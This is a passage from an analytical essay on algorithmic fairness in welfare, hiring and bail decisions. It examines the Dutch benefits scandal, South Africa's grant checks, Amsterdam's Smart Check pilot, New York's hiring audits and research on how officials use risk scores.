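Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often reclaimed a whole year's payments because of small errors on a form, and many families fell deep into debt. From 2013 it used a risk model to select claims for checking. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model used nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring claims were not told why the scores were high. In December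 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

Some of the parents could object that they were treated worse than others because the model used nationality. Removing nationality from the model would not have helped a parent learn what she had supposedly done wrong, or helped an official explain it to her. The model was also only part of the problem, because it chose whom to check, but officials demanded the money. For years the courts upheld the rule that a family could lose the entire benefit over a small error.

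In South Africa, the automated checks themselves led to refusals. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults with less than R624 a month to live on. People could apply only online. The system compared their details with government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checked with their banks how much money had come into their accounts. If the two checks gave different results, the bank check overrode the database check.

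Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, declared both checks unconstitutional. The databases were out of date, and the bank check counted every deposit as income. Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 to hold for a relative. The system would refuse her, as it would refuse anyone else with R700 in deposits. She could appeal, but the regulations barred new evidence, so she could not submit a letter from the relative. The High Court also struck down that rule and ordered the government to accept applications in person. It held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments.

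This case illustrates the value of an appeal for correcting errors, since the woman in the example has evidence that no bank record contains. It does not show that an accurate decision can be unjust, because the checks were inaccurate. The applicants cited a 2021 research estimate that the grant system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

The National Treasury argued that the bank check was the most reliable proof of income available and a necessary protection against fraud in such a large scheme. Twala accepted that the risk of abuse was huge, but not that it justified excluding people who qualified. The court did not object to collecting financial information, since it upheld the application form's questions about how people support themselves. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark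 Gaffley stresses that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful. A government short of money can openly narrow the rules for a grant, which is much easier to justify than keeping the rules and turning away people who meet them.

The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 but had not ruled three months later, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people currently receive the grant, but the government estimated in the High Court case that 18.3 million were poor enough to qualify.

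### What benefit claimants think

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the US and UK about faster but less accurate welfare decisions. In the first of three studies, 987 Americans compared a public servant who takes eight weeks with an AI program that is one to six weeks faster but makes 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

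| | US study | UK study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987, of whom 20% were claimants | 1,462, of whom 48% were claimants |
| Extra wrongful rejections people would accept to save a week | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much lower claimants rated the AI than non-claimants did | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' ratings | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |

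The differences between the groups are modest, but non-claimants misjudged claimants even in the UK study, where participants were paid for accurate guesses. British claimants guessed non-claimants' ratings to within about a point. In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants cared about accuracy about equally, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

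Some participants in the UK study were also told that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but the information had no statistically significant effect on whether they preferred the AI (p = 0.21). The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), a press release about the research, says the information slightly increased trust, a stronger claim than the published result supports. Some people may have objected to the AI for reasons an appeal does not address. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, its average rating was 45.4, just below the midpoint.

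A welfare office can learn from these surveys which mistakes claimants most want to avoid, and that it should not rely on other people's guesses about this. But the finding that an appeal did not make AI more popular does not show that appeals are unnecessary. A claimant may doubt that an appeal would succeed, as many South Africans had reason to, and still have a right to one.

In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that a fair system must both meet formal criteria and seem fair to the people subject to its decisions. But they also say that people judge fairness by their own, often inaccurate, ideas of how a system works. If so, a false rumour could make a just system count as unfair, and good publicity could help an unjust one count as fair.

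People's opinions are better evidence of how much a decision hurts than of whether it is just. Stevenson and Mayson's respondents know something about how much they would hate a month in jail, and a court that ignored their answers would probably underestimate the harm it does. But whether the court may impose that harm on an innocent person to protect someone else is a moral question that a median answer cannot settle.

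## What happened when public bodies and employers adopted fairness criteria?

While the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was unfolding, Amsterdam officials were designing Smart Check, a welfare algorithm they hoped would be fair. The city chose a formal fairness criterion, adjusted the model when it failed that criterion, and then tried it on real applicants. It also gave journalists the code and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results.

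### Smart Check and its labels

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted its Smart Check algorithm to take over the initial screening, so that it could investigate fewer people and be right more often. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that officials hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

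The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the city tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The city chose a type of model that lets officials see how each fact affects a score. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, an official Dutch list of government algorithms, one employee would check the flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the application.

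The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, so the model could learn caseworkers' biases. The training cases also differed from the people the model would screen. More than half of the cases had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

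### The criterion Amsterdam chose

The journalists published these figures for the city's first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those flagged, share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Of the whole group, share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The pattern is the same as in the COMPAS dispute. Among applicants who had done nothing to justify an investigation, non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones, but a flag was more reliable for non-Dutch applicants.

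The base rates follow from the second and fourth rows. The share of a whole group that a model wrongly flags is the group's false positive rate times its share of negatives, or FPR × (1 − p), where p is the base rate. For Dutch applicants, 1 − p is 13.7/25.9, or 0.53, so the base rate is about 47%. The same calculation gives about 60% for non-Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports does not specify which dataset these figures describe. The high base rates are consistent with the data used to train and test the model. But the non-Dutch share in the fourth row is 1.29 times the Dutch share, which matches the 30% gap the journalists report for a later trial on recent applications. Either way, the base rates are far above the 7% whom caseworkers flagged, so they do not show how common wrongdoing is among all applicants.

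Amsterdam decided to equalise the measure in the fourth row. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms people, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected equal positive predictive value because it thought that criterion focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's guide for staff who build algorithms, notes that the chosen measure is practical because a city needs only each group's size and number of wrongful flags. The city can calculate it without finding out how many of the people it never investigated were innocent.

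However, the measure can be equal across groups while innocent people in one group are more likely to be flagged. Suppose the city had brought both shares to 15%. With base rates of 47% and 60%, the false positive rates would be 28% and 38%, so an innocent non-Dutch applicant would be about a third more likely to be flagged. The criterion is therefore useful for assessing how many needless investigations a community has to bear, but not for assessing whether an innocent person was more likely to be flagged because of her group.

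The handbook also gives the wrong formula for equalised odds, which could lead an official to test the wrong thing. The formula divides true positives by all positive predictions, which gives positive predictive value. Even COMPAS would seem to come close to equal error rates by that formula.

### Reweighting and the pilot

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

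To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Suppose, for example, that 100 Western applicants include 40 whose cases merit investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants include 60. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have a weighted count of about 50. Adjusting the remaining cases in the opposite direction keeps each group's total at 100. Traits that reveal nationality then become less useful for predicting which cases merit investigation.

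In the city's tests, this almost eliminated the gap between the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged. But it widened the gap in how reliable flags were for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against groups such as women with a migration background.

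In a pilot that ended in the summer of 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city also carried out more investigations than before, but they were hardly more likely to find a problem.

The threshold was probably too low. If 7% of real applications deserved investigation and the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants stayed the same, the model would flag 27% of applications, and 89% of those flags would be wrong. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have reduced the number of flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

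The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It describes a final evaluation in which the model appeared to do better than the old method and made fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings, because more investigations with about the same success rate would mean more false positives. The journalists' account is easier to check because they published their data and code. But they report that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

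The city may have been right to call the evidence on bias inconclusive. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. Women would have been wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but even if the true error rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A small pilot could not establish a bias of this size or rule it out.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that it would avoid discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

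A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate. No change to the error rates could have met that objection. The city dropped some variables in response but went ahead. When the project stopped, applications went back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found to be biased.

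### Does closing one gap always widen another?

The impossibility theorem implies that the gaps between groups cannot all be zero when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but it does not rule out reducing all of them. Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorem when it compares fairness criteria to a game of whack-a-mole and says that reducing one kind of bias is mathematically guaranteed to increase another.

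The first model's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had randomly cancelled one in five of its flags on non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants, before | Non-Dutch applicants, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 35.1% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 41% | 53% |
| Of those flagged, share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
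| Of the whole group, share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | 14.1% |

Four of the gaps shrink and the fifth stays the same. The policy would still be poor because it treats people with the same score differently according to nationality and misses more of the cases the city wanted to find. The reweighting made the reliability of flags less equal between groups because of how it changed this particular model, so the journalists' findings about Smart Check hold, although their general claim does not.

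### A British department that kept its model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions kept using a fraud-detection model after finding that its results were unequal across groups. The model is used to detect possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department analysed it in February 2024 and found statistically significant disparities linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to documents released later that year. The analysis did not cover race or sex. The department said the findings raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because an official makes the final decision on each payment.

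Amsterdam chose its criterion because of the delay and stress caused by investigations that should never have started. An official's review can't undo that harm, though it may prevent a wrongful refusal.

### When a vendor controls the model

Amsterdam could retrain its model because the city had built it. Many public bodies buy software they cannot inspect or change, so they can only adjust its scores or decisions. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what such adjustments achieve in early warning systems, which colleges use to find students who may need help to finish their programmes.

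The researchers used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they trained a replica of the same general type and treated it as a black box. The replica predicted whether a student would complete the programme within the allowed time. Students who left for lack of money or transferred to another college counted as unsuccessful.

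The researchers applied six published correction methods, some of which they had to adapt, and checked the results on 42,138 records they had set aside. The table shows three of the methods. A missed student is one whom the system did not flag but who was later unsuccessful.

| Method | Group | Unsuccessful students missed, before and after | Successful students flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
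| Equalise results for successful students by gender | Women | 56%, 84% | 3.4%, 0.2% |
| | Men | 41%, 73% | 6.9%, 0.5% |
| Change predictions for the smaller group | International | 56%, 77% | 1.9%, 1.0% |
| | Domestic | 44%, 44% | 7.9%, 7.9% |
| Flag about half of each group | International | 56%, 9% | 1.9%, 50% |
| | Domestic | 44%, 16% | 7.9%, 37% |

The first method nearly closed the gap between successful men and women, but only by flagging hardly anyone. Far more students who needed help would have been left off advisers' lists. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the measured criterion improves while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse.

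The second method widened the gap it was meant to reduce. It assumed that the smaller group, international students, was disadvantaged, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them and only 76% of domestic students. All 706 changes applied to international students. Another method made the same assumption and widened the gap from 16 to 21 percentage points.

The third method would be useless in practice, because at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. Two of the remaining methods changed very little.

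The study gives only limited evidence about the products colleges buy. It covers one college, and the researchers could not check whether their replica's predictions resembled the vendor's. They also chose to identify disadvantage by group size, a mistake that a college that knew its students might not make. When they set the two methods to favour the group with fewer predicted successes instead, one narrowed the gap to 8.6 points but missed more unsuccessful domestic students, and the other changed nothing. The result for men and women doesn't depend on that choice, and it shows why a college should look at who gets help as well as at the criterion.

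### The four-fifths rule in hiring

US employers have had a numerical test for hiring procedures since 1978. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a procedure as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If an employer interviews 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the procedure fails the test.

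The rule is a loose version of statistical parity. The City of Amsterdam's handbook describes a ratio below 80% as discrimination under US law, but failing the test does not by itself make a procedure illegal. The employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity. The law thus uses the ratio much as Fleisher uses fairness criteria, as evidence that calls for investigation.

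The result of the four-fifths rule can depend on whether one compares selection rates or rejection rates. If an employer rejects 5% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the selection rates are 95% and 80%. Their ratio is 0.84, which passes, although Black applicants are four times as likely to be rejected. When the numbers are small, one or two hires can change the result. Agencies can therefore also consider whether a difference is statistically and practically significant.

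Pymetrics, whose game-based screening Bommasani and colleagues studied, built the four-fifths rule into its software and tested models against it before employers used them. A 2021 audit by Christo Wilson and colleagues found that the software carried out this test as the company described. But passing the test does not show that a model can identify good workers, since random selection would usually pass too.

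### New York City's bias audits

New York City has required audits of some automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer can use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city.

The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as the four-fifths rule, for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can hide a disparity at the top of the ranking. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but the ten highest scorers are all men. The ratio is 1, but an employer who interviews only those ten will interview no women.

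The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. The law does not require the auditor to examine error rates, age or disability, or to test whether the tool predicts job performance. It also covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs qualify.

Few employers have published audits. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them. Some of the other 373 may not have used a covered tool, so the missing reports don't prove that they broke the law, but an outsider cannot tell which employers used one. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found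 at least 17 possible cases.

### The case against Workday

A lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software to many large employers, tests whether a software vendor, as well as the employer, can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

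In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. Disparate impact claims concern a practice's unequal effects and don't require proof of intent. Lin accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated screening to its software. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim if they had applied since September 2020.

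Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. To decide that, the court will need evidence of how the tools affect older applicants' chances, which New York City's law does not require audits to provide.

### What the law requires

US federal policy has turned against claims of disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate this kind of liability as far as possible and required agencies to give low priority to enforcing such claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, then moved to close its pending disparate impact cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money.

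But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Applicants can still sue without the government's help, though gathering evidence about a vendor's software is expensive. Some states have also added rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 make an employer's bias testing relevant to discrimination claims.

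The EU's AI Act instead regulates how organisations build and use AI systems. It classifies many tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent and reduce them. They must also document the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies that use such a system must assess its effects on fundamental rights, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation.

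These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

The Act doesn't require equal error rates, statistical parity or any other particular criterion, so two providers could choose conflicting ones and both try to comply. A report by the researcher Hilde Weerts concludes that measuring bias may not be enough to assess the risk of discrimination, according to *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site. Nearly thirty Dutch organisations have written a joint, non-binding guideline on using fairness methods in profiling algorithms.

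## Can fairness metrics stand in for justice?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor New York City's audit law specifies which fairness criterion a decision must meet, and some researchers doubt that meeting any of them could show that a decision is just. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness metrics describe a model, while justice is a property of the whole institution that uses it, including its officials, rules and appeals. A category error is describing one kind of thing in terms that only fit another. Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, says the work left him disillusioned with the field.

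Selbst, boyd and colleagues had already used the same phrase in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). They trace the error to abstraction, computer science's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but one who fires her for another reason may not. The outcome is the same, so a metric that measures only outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases.

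### Why harms persist

Narayanan credits the field with some successes. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and a British police force changed a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. But he thinks such cases are rare, and gives three reasons why the harms usually persist.

A gap between groups may be a symptom of an institution that works badly in other ways. Some employers screen applicants for shop and call centre jobs with games or automated video interviews, and vendors advertise that these tools have passed bias audits. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its tool predicts job performance. Journalists testing one video tool found that the same recording scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Even if such a tool rejected every group at the same rate, applicants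 would still have to go through a screening that may not measure anything useful. Employers rarely screen software engineers this way, so the burden falls mainly on lower-paid workers. An audit of a single tool cannot detect that unequal burden.

Another reason is that many systems offer no proper explanation or appeal, as in the Dutch benefits scandal. Narayanan finds that institutions are more willing to fix a statistical gap than to add these protections. Appeals require staff, and institutions often automate to save on staff.

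The remaining cases involve political disagreement. In 2016 journalists found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen neighbourhoods based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks a policy that only minimises cost is unjust here because it perpetuates old inequalities, but he doesn't think scholars can settle how much one company must do to repair a country's past injustices. People can devise a fairness definition to support almost any answer to that question.

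These reasons show that fairness metrics miss a great deal, but they do not show that the metrics are irrelevant to justice. The argument about Amazon began with a comparison of two groups' rates, and without that comparison few people would have known there was an issue.

### Does Green escape the impossibility theorem?

Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, object to the common description of the impossibility theorem as the "impossibility of fairness". The theorem rules out balancing three particular statistics at once, and they call the broader reading "mistaking the map for the territory". They worry people will conclude that every choice is equally arbitrary. The debate also distracted researchers from COMPAS's high error rates for both races, which would be a concern even if the rates were equal.

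They also worry that a tool can change what a decision is about. A judge passing sentence is supposed to consider punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation as well as the risk of another crime. If a tool measures only risk, judges may give risk more weight, even though no legislature has decided they should.

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, proposes an alternative. He calls the usual approach "formal" because it examines one decision in isolation. A perfect prediction would be calibrated and have equal error rates, but if discrimination has left Black defendants at higher risk of reoffending, a court that followed it would still jail a larger share of them. His "substantive" approach has three steps:

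1. Ask whether the differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy, such as a racial one, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both is no, the usual fairness criteria are appropriate.
2. Otherwise, look for reforms outside the prediction. Better housing and education could reduce the differences in risk, and courts could respond to high risk with support instead of jail.
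3. Only then ask whether an algorithm would help, for example by speeding up the clearing of old criminal records.

Green's reforms make the conflict between the criteria matter less, but they don't remove it. If the court in the worked example offered housing instead of jail, its error rates would still differ between the groups, and positives who scored too low to get a place could complain. Equalising the base rates would remove the conflict, but that could take decades, and the court has to decide about defendants in the meantime.

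Green accepts that his approach is not a precise plan and that people will disagree about which hierarchies are unjust. Its main advantage is that it includes options beyond choosing between calibration and equal error rates.

### When officials ignore the score

A tool's metrics may be a poor guide to the decisions people make with it. Selbst and colleagues point out that a guarantee of fairness can fail if judges follow the tool only some of the time. Suppose a tool recommends release for 80 of every 100 negatives in both a rural and an urban county, so its false positive rate is 20% in each. Judges detain everyone the tool flags, but they follow its recommendations to release negatives 90% of the time in the rural county and 70% in the urban one. They therefore release 72 of every 100 negatives in the rural county and 56 in the urban one, so the courts' false positive rates are 28% and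 44%.

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. The American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, reported that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) separated the effect of the recommendations from that of the scores. Kentucky's judges already received risk levels before June 2011. From then on, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but the scoring method stayed the same. Albright compared these defendants with high-risk ones, who received no new recommendation, before and after the change.

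Before the change, about 30% of both Black and white defendants got bail without having to pay. The recommendation raised this share by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants were then 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to get such bail. If judges had followed every recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because of the difference in risk levels.

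Most of the racial difference in responses to the recommendation came from differences between judges. Judges with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation, and once Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. She suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if someone they release is rearrested, and that they may feel less protected in racially mixed places. An audit of the tool would not have found this problem, because the tool gave the same recommendation to Black and white defendants with the same score.

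Child welfare workers may pay even less attention to scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of meetings where teams in Douglas County, Colorado, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, 2026). The county randomly chose some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. These teams looked at the score only after discussing the report.

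Across the 207 reports in the transcripts, the researchers found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a score changed the outcome. Workers welcomed scores that matched their own judgment, found middling scores uninformative, and usually explained away scores that conflicted with it. One team decided not to investigate a child with a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already looked into them.

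The workers may have been right. The score used 460 facts from past records but nothing from the new report, so it could not reflect a recent injury. The study also covers only one county, soon after it began using the tool, and the workers knew researchers were recording them.

Other child welfare studies found larger effects. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, found that supervisors who saw a score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities grew. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) examined 121 counties and found that such tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1%, mostly among lower-risk, Hispanic and Black children.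 In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the disparity between Black and white children in decisions to investigate was 20% under the algorithm alone, and workers' own judgement reduced it to 9%.

Officials' discretion widened a racial gap in Kentucky and narrowed one in Allegheny County, and no one could have predicted either result from a tool's metrics. But the quality of a model still matters, because supervisors in Northampton County could direct help to the right children only if its score was informative. Narayanan's claim that a model's statistics have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people is too strong where software acts without an official, as when the hospital automatically selected patients above a certain score.

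### Using metrics to find problems

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan take a more moderate position in their textbook. As Narayanan summarises it, unequal error rates can be a meaningful warning that a decision system as a whole discriminates, but no metric should be a constraint on a model. *A broader view of discrimination*, another chapter of the book, adds that only a small fraction of possible fairness interventions are technical fixes.

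This position helps explain why measuring a gap did good in one earlier case and harm in another. Obermeyer's team used a gap as a clue to what was wrong with the health software. In the Canadian college study, one correction method targeted the gap itself and nearly closed it by flagging hardly anyone.

Fairness metrics are poor at detecting injustices that produce no gap between groups. A gap is a reason to investigate, but investigation should not stop just because none is found. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Few people might then have looked further, but it would still be debatable whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not committed.

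Organisations can also monitor more than disparities. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops with nine employees of Kiva, a non-profit that lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. The participants discussed how to judge software that recommends loans to lenders, including whether its process is fair and whether it treats people with respect. The resulting indicators are meant to start discussions among staff. Because no borrowers took part, the indicators may leave out what matters most to them.

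Although Hedden calls algorithms themselves fair or unfair, he thinks the best way to remedy an injustice may be to change society or how people use a prediction, rather than the algorithm. His practical advice is therefore close to Green's. They could agree that a court should stop jailing people based on a calibrated score, even if Hedden still called the score fair. The difference in wording matters mainly when a vendor advertises a "fair" tool, because a buyer may assume that decisions made with it will be fair too.

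### Compared with what?

Supporters of algorithms often reply that the alternative is a human official, whose biases are harder to measure and correct. The maker of the health software, for example, removed most of the measured disparity by changing what the model predicted. A hospital would struggle to change the judgement of all its doctors so quickly.

The best-known comparison between judges and an algorithm is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. They studied bail decisions in New York City but could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. One of their solutions relied on similar cases going to judges who differed in strictness. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose which to jail, until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge would. They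 then compared its results with the stricter judge's.

Narayanan reports that simulations suggested the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly meant missing a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

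The figures describe what would happen if judges followed the algorithm, but Kentucky's experience shows that they may not. Later research on bail found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used information the algorithm didn't have. Banning overrides would prevent the mistakes of the 90%, but it would also prevent the improvements made by the 10%.

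These comparisons also assume that a good decision is one that prevents missed hearings or arrests. Judges sometimes override a score for reasons unrelated to risk, such as a young defendant's lesser responsibility for what he did. An evaluation that considers only risk will count some of these decisions as mistakes.

The argument from measurability is sound but limited. Albright's study shows that researchers can find disparities in human decisions too, if they have enough cases. A tool's more distinctive advantage is that an institution can change it quickly. That helps only if the institution acts on what it finds. The British welfare department, for example, kept its model after finding disparities.

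### Leaving the model alone

An institution can often make its decisions fairer without changing the model. The court in the worked example could raise its threshold above 0.7 and release everybody. That would free the 24 people it now detains needlessly and remove the gap in error rates, but the police would rearrest 56 more people. Narayanan notes that studies comparing judges with algorithms usually leave out the question of where the threshold should be. Stevenson and Mayson's survey suggests that courts set it far too low.

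A welfare office may do better to expand a programme than to improve its predictions. In an invented example, 100 of the 1,000 families on an office's list badly need a support worker, and the office's model helps it reach 60 of them with 200 visits. The office then receives extra money and can afford either to expand the programme or to improve the model's predictions.

| Use of the extra money | Visits | Families in need reached |
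|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60 |
| A better model | 200 | 70 |
| More visits, with the same model | 300 | 75 |

The last row assumes that 15 of the next 100 families on the list are in need. If only eight were, the better model would be preferable. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, widening access does more good than improving prediction. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), Unai Fischer-Abaigar, Christoph Kern and Perdomo extend the comparison to programmes for the people in greatest need, using long-term unemployment in Germany as a case study. Widening access can also ease disputes about fairness, because an office that can visit every family doesn't have to decide whom to leave out.

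Even an accurate prediction may not identify the people a programme would help. Narayanan describes two students who are equally likely to leave college, one because she is failing her courses and the other because he wants to start a company. Academic support would help the first much more than the second. The college needs to know what difference its support would make, which it can't learn from a prediction of who will leave alone.

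Some institutions could do without individual predictions. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that decisions based on predicting people's futures often fail by the institution's own standards. For example, the predicted outcome may not match the institution's real goal, and some outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. The usual alternative is to rank people by broad public categories, as the United States did with scarce Covid vaccines. One study estimated that vaccinating the most socially active people first would have saved far more lives. Narayanan defends the categories because they balanced several aims, including a duty to protect the frailest.

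A court could similarly rule out detention for minor charges. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending, although other things may have changed at the same time. Such a rule is easy to understand and challenge, but fairness criteria would still conflict, as they do however a court decides whom to detain.

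### Who should choose the criterion?

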